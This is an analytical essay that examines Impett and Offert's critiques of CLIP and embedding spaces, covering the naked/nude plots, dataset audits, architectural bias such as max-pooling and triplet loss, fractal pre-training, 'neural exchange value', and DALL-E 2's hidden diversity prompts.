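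To see how the plot works, suppose that CLIP's embeddings had only three dimensions and every vector had length 1. Suppose also that "naked" is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "nude" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so the two vectors point in almost the same direction. Three pictures would then score as follows.

| Picture | Embedding | "Naked" | "Nude" | Nude minus naked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
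| Reclining figure | (0.48, 0.64, 0.6) | 0.768 | 0.800 | +0.032 |
| Standing figure | (0.64, 0.48, 0.6) | 0.800 | 0.768 | −0.032 |
| Landscape | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The landscape sits at the bottom left of the plot and both figures near the top right, on either side of the diagonal. For a picture p and texts u ("nude") and n ("naked"), the difference between the scores is

p · u − p · n = p · (u − n)

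Here u − n is (−0.2, 0.2, 0), so the difference is a fifth of the gap between the picture's second and first entries. In general, if two texts have a cosine similarity of c, any picture's scores for them can differ by at most √(2 − 2c), which is 0.283 when c is 0.96 and 0.141 when c is 0.99. All pictures must therefore cluster more tightly around the diagonal as the texts get closer.

The diagonal therefore provides no information about art. Photographs of lorries would also fall near it, and anyone can measure how close the two words are without using a picture. The art-historical reading depends on the variation that the diagonal doesn't account for. In the example, that is a difference of 0.032, while the scores for figures and landscape differ by up to 0.8, 25 times as much.

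Real scores are lower, and the gaps between them are often smaller. In *Ethology of Latent Spaces*, Boisnard (2026) used OpenAI's CLIP to compare pictures of 15 African masks with the phrases "apolitical neutral" and "political engaged". The scores ranged from about 0.10 to 0.17, and each mask's two scores differed by 0.001 to 0.028.

All 15 masks were nearer to "apolitical neutral", and even a small gap can be meaningful if it recurs across many pictures. But one phrase may score higher than another on almost any picture. If chairs and landscapes also come out as apolitical by 0.015, then a mask with that gap is only average. A researcher can correct for this by subtracting each phrase's average score over a broad set of pictures from its score for the mask. The same correction would improve 2D CLIP, where an offset between the two words could affect which side of the diagonal a picture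 falls on.

### Whether critics can still study the data

The easiest premise to dispute is that datasets have become too large to inspect. Impett and Offert themselves cite an audit of LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million image-text pairs, that found misogyny, pornography and malignant stereotypes. They also cite David Thiel, who found hundreds of suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a set of more than 5 billion pairs since withdrawn from research use. Nobody could look through such large collections by hand, but software can search them for particular kinds of content. *Exposing.ai* does something similar for face datasets.

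Newer audits, such as *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), also examine how bias carries over from the data to the finished model. That paper labels the people in the dataset's pictures. The labels are public, so other researchers can use them to test their own explanations.

The secrecy of CLIP's training data is a better reason than its size for studying the model instead. OpenAI has not released the image-caption pairs it used, and an audit of LAION can't reveal what they contained. However, a similar model, OpenCLIP, was trained on LAION data. Researchers could repeat the naked and nude experiment on OpenCLIP, use the plot to predict which pictures the web labels "nude", and then check the captions in LAION. If the predictions failed, there would be little reason to trust the same inference about CLIP.

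The abstract of a conference talk listed by AI Forensics describes the route from training data to trained model as "messy and indirect". If so, even a complete inventory of the training pictures wouldn't settle what the model had learned from them. This is a good reason to study models directly, and it would hold even if the training data were small and public. But it also makes it harder to infer the data from the model. A high "nude" score for odalisques, for example, can't by itself show what the web contains.

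Impett has since returned to datasets in "Digital Art History for Datasets: For an Iconology of AI", his chapter in Brown's *Artificial Intelligence and Art History* (2026). Iconology is the branch of art history that interprets pictures through the culture that made them. The illustrations listed in Brown's contents pages include 2D CLIP plots, an image generator's pictures of "lawyers" and "nurses", and an example of *Nachleben* in a neural network. *Nachleben*, or afterlife, was Warburg's word for the survival of old images in later ones. *Artificially Intelligent Art History?* (2026), a conference abstract, argues, however, that systems such as CLIP train mostly on surface features and so fall short of Warburg's way of reading images in context.

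### Telling the model from the collection

Impett and Offert themselves raise another difficulty when they ask how much the plot reveals about the Art Institute and how much about CLIP. They don't expect to separate the two cleanly. They write in the abstract of the journal version that reading a corpus through a network always involves "doing the reverse", that is, reading the network through the corpus.

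One of their own searches shows how easily the two are confused. When they searched the Metropolitan Museum's collection for "Mondrian", CLIP returned unrelated objects photographed with a colour calibration card. The card's coloured rectangles look like a Mondrian, but they come from the museum's photography studio. Statues might likewise score as "naked" because of the way museums photograph them. A reader of the plot could then mistake a habit of photographers for an association between nakedness and the male body.

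The usual remedy is to change one thing at a time. A researcher could photograph the same statue against several backgrounds, or compare a painting with an engraving made after it. Running several museums' collections through CLIP would show which patterns are specific to the Chicago collection. Art historians could sort the pictures into naked and nude without seeing the scores, providing a baseline for comparison with CLIP's answers. Impett and Offert call their experiments suggestions for further work, and propose comparing paintings with photographs and examining how CLIP relates the words to one another.

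Impett and Offert put both of their tools, CLIP-MAP and 2D CLIP, online so that others could reproduce the results. 2D CLIP runs in the user's browser, so a museum can use it on its pictures without uploading them to a server.

### Other models and other words

Both experiments use a single model, and later work shows that results can differ widely between models. Boisnard scored 301 artworks with OpenAI's CLIP, OpenCLIP and Google's SigLIP. He counted a work as politically engaged if it lay nearer to "political engaged" than to "apolitical neutral". The share of engaged works was 33.3 percent with CLIP, 4 percent with OpenCLIP and 59.4 percent with SigLIP. On a scale from aesthetic to colonial, SigLIP placed 9.2 percent of the works on the colonial side and OpenCLIP placed 81.8 percent there.

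These percentages probably exaggerate the disagreement, because a small constant offset can push most of a collection across the midpoint. On a scale from dark to bright, CLIP put 97.7 percent of the artworks on the bright side, which is implausible for a collection that includes Rembrandt and La Tour. A constant offset doesn't change rankings, but the models' rankings still differ. SigLIP ranks two African masks as the most politically engaged works, while CLIP ranks one of them among the ten least engaged.

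Boisnard suggests that captions in SigLIP's training data often discuss African art in political terms. He acknowledges that he can't separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture, since two of the three datasets are secret. He also expects that other wordings would give other results, which he takes as support for his view that such spaces have no stable meaning. This sensitivity to wording would equally weaken any conclusion drawn from one pair of phrases, including "naked" and "nude". Repeating the test with "a painting of a nude", "an unclothed woman" and similar phrases would show which findings depend on the wording.

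CLIP's performance on art is uneven even where the labels are less contested. In *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?*, Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues (2025) tested nine versions on 1,521 works from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. When matching a work to a summary of its description, the versions ranked the correct match first 66 to 83 percent of the time. They ranked the correct artistic style first only 31.6 to 45.7 percent of the time, though the best version had it among its top five guesses in 83.1 percent of cases.

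If CLIP often misses the difference between Baroque and Rococo, a gap of a few hundredths between "naked" and "nude" needs independent support. But CLIP's mistakes followed a pattern, and Impett and Offert's method needs patterns. The best version confused neighbouring styles and fell back on "Academic" for Baroque, Romantic and Realist works. Asperti and colleagues could tell which answers were wrong because the gallery had already recorded the styles, whereas nobody can tell which of CLIP's answers about the nude are wrong.

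Other methods colour the regions of an image most responsible for its match with a text. Schneider (2026) compared seven of them in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, using nearly 2,000 artworks in which people had drawn boxes around figures and objects. The best method, CLIP Surgery, located the right area in 52 percent of cases in one dataset and 29 percent in the other, which had more small objects. For "nudity" it reached 66 percent.

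Such a map of Lefebvre's *Odalisque* could show whether the "nude" score comes from the body or from the red cushions. It would be less useful for studying the idea of the nude itself. Schneider asked 33 people to mark the relevant parts of seven artworks and then rank the maps. They largely agreed about a snake and about Monet's flowers, but not about "lustful".

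## Bias in architectures and in vector representation

Impett makes two claims about bias that doesn't come from the choice of training pictures. The first is that each part of a neural network, such as a type of layer or a measure of error, carries its own way of seeing. He proposed to study this in an AI Forensics subproject called "Scopic regimes of neural wiring". The second is about embeddings. In their book *Vector Media* (April 2026), he and Offert argue that turning pictures, words and sounds into comparable vectors changes what counts as knowledge. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second. For example, a network that sorts handwritten digits has preferences built into its layers, but it doesn't compare different media.

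### What the wiring keeps and discards

In his outline for AI Forensics, Impett wants to study a neural network's "wiring" as a cultural product, as well as its training data, because engineers designed the wiring. His list of parts includes max-pooling, skip connections, attention layers and the triplet loss. He starts from the usual view of human sight, in which the eye and brain belong to nature, while experience, language, class and gender belong to culture. When people apply this division to machines, they look for culture only in the training data.

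Max-pooling shrinks a grid of numbers by keeping only the largest value in each small block. Suppose a layer has measured how strongly each spot in a picture resembles a vertical edge, and four neighbouring spots have the values 0, 9, 2 and 1. The next layer receives only the 9, and would receive the same 9 if the edge were in another corner of the block. The network therefore records that there is an edge but loses its exact position. This helps with naming objects, since a cat should get the same label wherever it is in the frame. Max-pooling is less suited to studying a painting in which a tiny gap separates two hands.

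Engineers who need that detail back can add skip connections, which copy information from early layers directly to later ones. In *The Market in the Model*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the U-Net, a design that uses these connections, from biomedical microscopy to the image generator Stable Diffusion. In medicine, the network outlined structures in a particular patient's body, and a doctor could check the result against that body. A generator starts from random noise, so there is no original to check the image against. A design can therefore stay in use without the purpose that first justified it, and its wiring alone doesn't determine what a network is for, since the same connections help to find a tumour and to draw fur.

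The triplet loss deals directly with likeness. Training uses three pictures at a time: an anchor a, a "positive" p that should end up near it, and a "negative" n that should end up further away. If d is the distance between two embeddings, the loss is

L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + α)

The margin α is how much further the negative n must be from the anchor a than the positive p is. If α is 1, d(a, p) is 3 and d(a, n) is 3.5, the loss is 0.5, and training adjusts the weights to bring p closer to a or move n further away. Once n is at least 1 further from a than p is, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer affects the weights.

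The result depends on the choice of p and n. Given a portrait by Titian, the positive could be another painter's portrait of the same sitter, or Titian's portrait of someone else. The first choice teaches the network to match faces, and the second teaches it to match styles. *Ähnlichkeit*, a German text on similarity and digital images, stresses that ideas of likeness have changed throughout history, as have the media people use to detect it. Although choosing the pictures is arguably a matter of data rather than architecture, the loss itself requires one picture to be nearer than the other and cannot record that each resembles the anchor in a different respect.

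### Training on fractals

Impett's example of an architecture without outside data is a convolutional network trained entirely on fractals, intricate patterns that a computer can generate from a short formula. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across a whole picture. He writes that training on fractals can produce a "workable" vision algorithm, and that this algorithm obviously has a way of seeing too.

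Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-training without Natural Images*, tested how useful fractals are for pre-training. To draw a fractal, their program repeatedly moves a point, each time applying a transformation chosen at random from a set of two to eight simple ones, and marks where it lands. Each set of transformations defines a category, and small changes to the set's numbers produce variants. The basic dataset had 1,000 categories with 1,000 pictures each. A network first learned to sort these pictures and was then fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a new task, with real photographs.

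After fine-tuning, versions of this network reached 92.9 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a test with ten kinds of object, and 80.0 percent on a 100-category part of ImageNet. Kataoka and colleagues report that fractals beat photographs as a starting point in some settings but not all. *FDIF* (2026) reports a stronger result: a network that began with a larger fractal dataset scored 83.8 percent on ImageNet's standard 1,000 categories after fine-tuning. This nearly matched starting from JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million photographs, while using 14.2 times fewer images.

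Fractals may not be special, since *How to Sample High Quality 3D Fractals for Action Recognition Pre-Training?* (2026) describes similar success with patterns of concentric waves. But *Stylized Structural Patterns for Improved Neural Network Pre-training* (2025) found that existing synthetic datasets still do significantly worse than real ones, especially for generating images.

The fine-tuning weakens Impett's example considerably. A network trained only on fractals can tell fractals apart, but it has no category for a dog until someone trains it on labelled images of dogs. The experiments therefore don't show that a network can recognise things in the world without outside data. Impett could reply that by a way of seeing he means only responding to some patterns more than others, which even the fractal-only network does, but a light meter would also meet that standard.

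Photographs also influenced the fractals. Kataoka and colleagues chose fractals because they resemble natural objects, then picked the settings that gave the best results on photographs. For example, drawing small patches instead of single dots raised the CIFAR-10 score from 87.4 to 92.1 percent. Although they aren't photographs, the fractals are still training data, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture. To do that, researchers would need to train different architectures on the same images and compare them.

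Otake, Arakawa and colleagues (2026), in *FDSML*, come closer to such a test. They argue that sorting fractals into categories discards the gradual changes between one fractal and the next, so they used a triplet loss in which the positive is the fractal whose formula is numerically closer to the anchor's. In a search for photographs of the same kind of car, the first result was correct 78.4 percent of the time, up from 56.2 percent with the older method. For online products, the figure rose from 65.6 to 74.0 percent. But they also improved the fractal dataset, so the loss may not account for all of the gains.

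One of their checks supports Impett's argument better than his own example does. They compared the ranking by formula with a ranking by visible shape. The two agreed 80.6 percent of the time when all three fractals came from the same category, but only 46.8 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, when both candidates came from other categories. A network trained on those triplets would learn a likeness that doesn't match how the shapes look, because its designers had defined likeness by formula.

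The new method made a convolutional network more robust to damaged pictures but had mixed effects on transformers, which rely on attention layers. The evidence that network design also mattered is modest, because the two types of network had different training schedules.

### From vectors to neural exchange value

*Vector Media* (Impett and Offert, 2025) turns from the parts of a network to how it represents things. In a talk based on the book, Impett and Offert trace the history of this kind of representation from nineteenth-century work on vectors and dependent probabilities (the chance of one event given another) through computational biology in the 1980s to the multimodal models of the 2020s. The important change came in the 1990s, when researchers began to treat embedding as a geometry that could produce knowledge as well as represent it.

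According to Impett and Offert, computer scientists themselves called this a post-structuralist turn. Post-structuralism is a mostly French body of thought which holds that signs get their meaning from shifting relations to other signs. A vector space is somewhat similar, since it represents the word "king" by its position relative to other words rather than by a definition.

Multimodal models extend the same treatment to pictures and sound. Impett and Offert call this tendency "media collapse", and they use "neural exchange value" for the value a cultural object gains by entering such a space. According to the listing for *Vector Media* at the bookseller Abbey's, this value comes from the object's capacity to function as a vector, not from its meaning or context. The term recalls Marx, who distinguished a coat's exchange value, which is what it is worth in other goods, from its use in keeping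 someone warm. Salvaggio reports that Impett and Offert trace the idea to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who drew on Marx's account of exchange, though this history doesn't prove that vector spaces work like markets.

Salvaggio uses a dog photograph on an online forum to distinguish neural exchange value from price. The photograph's social value is what it communicates to other people, its neural exchange value is how it helps to position dogs relative to other things in a model, and its commodity value is what someone would pay for it. A photograph that nobody would buy can still have neural exchange value, while a painting worth millions has none if nobody has digitised it.

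Neural exchange value also differs from dataset bias. Even if a company balanced its training pictures perfectly by country, gender and period, CLIP would still turn each picture into a vector, and any two pictures would have a similarity score. Impett and Offert criticize this comparison itself, so adding better pictures would not answer their criticism.

The analogy with money is limited, because a vector from one model is meaningless in another, whereas a euro is worth the same in every shop. Vectors therefore make things comparable only within a model. Impett and Offert apparently accept this, since Salvaggio attributes to them the view that each model is its own market, with a map of the world incompatible with those of other models.

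Offert makes the stronger claim, in an abstract in AI Forensics' *Machine Bildwissenschaft* (2025), that cultural objects now gain significance "only" through their equivalence within machine learning systems. This may be true inside an image generator, but it is not true of culture in general, because people still travel to Madrid to see *Las Meninas*.

### King, man and woman

Impett and Offert's example of geometry that seems to produce knowledge is a well-known piece of word arithmetic. A program takes the vector for "king", subtracts "man", adds "woman" and looks for the nearest word. The result is supposed to be "queen", an answer nobody gave the program. Impett and Offert say that such arithmetic was imagined as a way to go beyond the training data and bring meaning back into the vectors.

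The usual test overstates how well the vector arithmetic works, because the program excludes the three query words from the possible answers.

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| king | (6, 2) |
| man | (1, 3) |
| woman | (1, 2) |
| queen | (6, −2) |

King − man + woman is (6, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with "king" and 0.88 with "queen", so "king" is the closer match. The program returns "queen" because it excludes "king". It could return "queen" even if subtracting "man" and adding "woman" changed nothing, as long as "queen" was the nearest other word to "king". Real vectors often behave this way, although some analogies do work without the exclusion.

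This doesn't refute the historical argument, which is about what researchers believed. A belief can shape a field even if it rests on a lenient test, and Impett and Offert could use the exclusion as evidence of wishful thinking. But it does weaken any claim that vector arithmetic produces knowledge, because some of the apparent discovery comes from a rule that a programmer added.

### Hidden words in DALL-E 2

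Offert and Thao Phan, a researcher at the Australian National University, apply a related argument to race in *A sign that spells* (2024). They examine DALL-E 2, the image generator that OpenAI released in April 2022, and cite a study in which 97 percent of its pictures for prompts such as "CEO" or "Director" showed people who looked white and male. In July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique to make the pictures more diverse, and reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds.

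The same day, the Twitter user Andy Baio entered the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". The pictures showed people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Baio concluded that OpenAI was secretly adding such words to some prompts and that they had ended up on the signs. Offert and Phan write that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user", meaning that it changed people's prompts and left the model as it was.

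Offert and Phan argue that CLIP performs "semantic compression", reducing a picture to 512 numbers that have meaning only in relation to other pictures' numbers. This process breaks down human concepts such as race and re-forms them as "machinic concepts". Whiteness remains the default, so OpenAI has to add words to prompts to counteract it. Offert and Phan therefore want critics to study the model as well as list the pictures missing from its training data.

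The hidden words are good evidence of how OpenAI dealt with the problem, but they don't show that vectors caused it. If most photographs of chief executives on the web show white men, a generator could reproduce that pattern with any method of representation. Offert and Phan themselves call the result accurate, in that it reproduces a whiteness already present in Western visual culture. To separate the effect of the vectors from that of the training pictures, someone would have to train the same model on balanced pictures and see whether the default remained.

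Salvaggio discusses a result that fits their argument better. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues asked an image generator for "an African man and his fancy house" and got a hut. "A wealthy African man" produced a man in a suit beside a similar hut. The model could evidently depict wealth, but didn't show it in the house. This could be a fault in how the model combines ideas, although a shortage of suitable captioned photographs might produce the same failure.

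Offert and Phan also rightly point out that the audit of LAION-400M relied on a search tool that ran on CLIP, so even this criticism of a dataset depended on a model. Datasets and models are more closely connected than Offert and Phan realise. They mistakenly name LAION as CLIP's training data, when LAION's makers used CLIP to decide which pictures to include.

Offert and Phan's mathematical warning is less convincing. They cite a result that, under broad conditions, a point's nearest and farthest neighbors become almost equally distant from it as the number of dimensions grows, and they infer that distances in such spaces lose much of their meaning. But training places related pictures close together, so the points are not scattered at random, and CLIP's searches would fail if its distances were meaningless. They also use this effect to explain why a shop recommends a second drill press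 to someone who has just bought one. A simpler explanation is that the system doesn't account for most people needing only one.

### Whether differences between media survive

Some engineers describe their own work much as Impett and Offert describe it. *Media Meets Communication in 6G* (2026) lists "modality interchangeability" as a benefit of shared embeddings, because a mobile network could replace one medium with another to suit the signal or the user's device. For example, a video might reach a phone as text.

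But a picture and its caption can be compared through their embeddings and still be told apart. Suppose the picture has the embedding (3, 4, 1) and the caption has (3, 4, −1), where the third number records the medium. Their cosine similarity of 24/26, or about 0.92, doesn't show this difference, but anyone with the vectors can still tell from the third number which is the picture.

Engineers sometimes preserve such differences on purpose. *Sequential Multimodal Evidence Optimization for Product Media Ranking in E-Commerce* (2026) describes a system that arranges pictures, videos and 3D models on a shopping page, and gives each type of medium its own 32-number vector because each persuades customers differently. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) reports that soundtracks were crucial for detecting where scenes begin, so embedding must have kept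 some of the information specific to sound.

These examples rule out a complete collapse of media, but Impett and Offert describe only a tendency towards one, and the shopping system partly supports them. It distinguishes a video from a photograph only to predict which will sell more. Netflix's engineers also say they can add a new medium without disturbing the applications that already use the embeddings. The defensible version of the claim is that a medium's peculiarities survive when they help with the task, so whoever sets the task decides which ones are kept.

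### Whether "ideology" adds anything

Engineers call the assumptions built into a learning method inductive biases, and no method can generalise from a limited number of examples without some. One example is max-pooling's insensitivity to exact position. Some engineers also think that bias has sources other than data. Offert and Phan quote the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who argues that a model's design contributes to harm as well. "Ideology" may therefore just be a grander word for what engineers can already describe.

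Impett and Offert's answer draws on Phil Agre, an AI researcher who became a critic of the field and described AI as "philosophy underneath". Agre wanted engineers to examine the philosophical assumptions in their technical work, which he called critical technical practice. On this view, "inductive bias" describes what a layer favours, while "ideology" raises the question of why engineers came to find that preference natural and whose purposes it serves. The difference is real if the history explains something. In Salvaggio's account of the U-Net it does, because engineers moved a medical tool into a setting where nobody could check its results against a body. Someone still has to make that case for max-pooling, which engineers may have adopted simply because it worked and needed little computation.

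It is also hard to say what would refute the argument about vectors, because Salvaggio reads very different pictures as fitting it. He gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "commodity" and varied the setting that controls how strongly a prompt steers the picture. A medium setting produced shelves of packaged goods, which he reads as the commodity form at its clearest. An extreme setting produced neon circles, which he reads as an image comparable with nothing, yet still within the "logic of commensurability".

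That is Salvaggio's reading, and the book's argument does not have to depend on it. The claim that embedding changes what counts as knowledge could be tested in a museum. If Impett and Offert are right, curators who adopt search by embedding should gradually spend less effort recording what the search doesn't use, such as who owned a picture. If the catalogues stayed as detailed as before, that would be strong evidence against the claim, at least for museums.

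The book has had little outside scrutiny, and no review seems to have appeared by late 2026. Johanna Drucker wrote its foreword, and Mercedes Bunz of meson press introduced it at a pre-launch event, according to AI Forensics' *Vector Media*. Offert discussed it on a philosophy podcast, in LEPHT HAND's *Can Machines Imagine?* Salvaggio uses its ideas in detail, but he belongs to Impett's research group and thanks Impett for comments on the draft. Salvaggio presents his study of architecture as an addition to dataset critique, and Impett and Offert likewise call the study of embedding spaces a "necessary complement" to the study of datasets.

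### Working on closed models

In "They are locking the black boxes", his 2025 report for the Max Planck institute in Rome, Impett warns that AI systems are increasingly closed and that scholars need new methods to analyse them. In late 2026, companies still keep the weights of the strongest models private, and the best models with public weights are some months behind.

Impett and Offert could study CLIP closely because OpenAI had published its weights. If a company sells only embeddings, a scholar can still plot a museum's pictures against words, but can't examine the layers that produced the pattern or be sure the model stayed the same between two experiments. If the company provides only finished pictures or text, the scholar has no similarity scores to plot and has to rely on prompts.

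Companies can block that method too. When Offert and Phan tried the "sign that spells" trick on DALL-E 3, ChatGPT rewrote the request and asked for a blank white sign. However, the interface showed the rewritten prompt, including the words "young East Asian male lawyer" where the user had written only "lawyer". Users could now see such additions without Baio's trick, but only because OpenAI chose to show them.

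Secrecy makes a model's wiring even harder to study, since nobody outside a company can examine the skip connections in a secret design. Salvaggio worked on Stable Diffusion because its makers had published its design and weights, but newer generators such as Flux have replaced the U-Net with a transformer. Scholars can repeat the work on newer open models, but whether the results also apply to a closed model depends on how similar its design is, which only the company knows.
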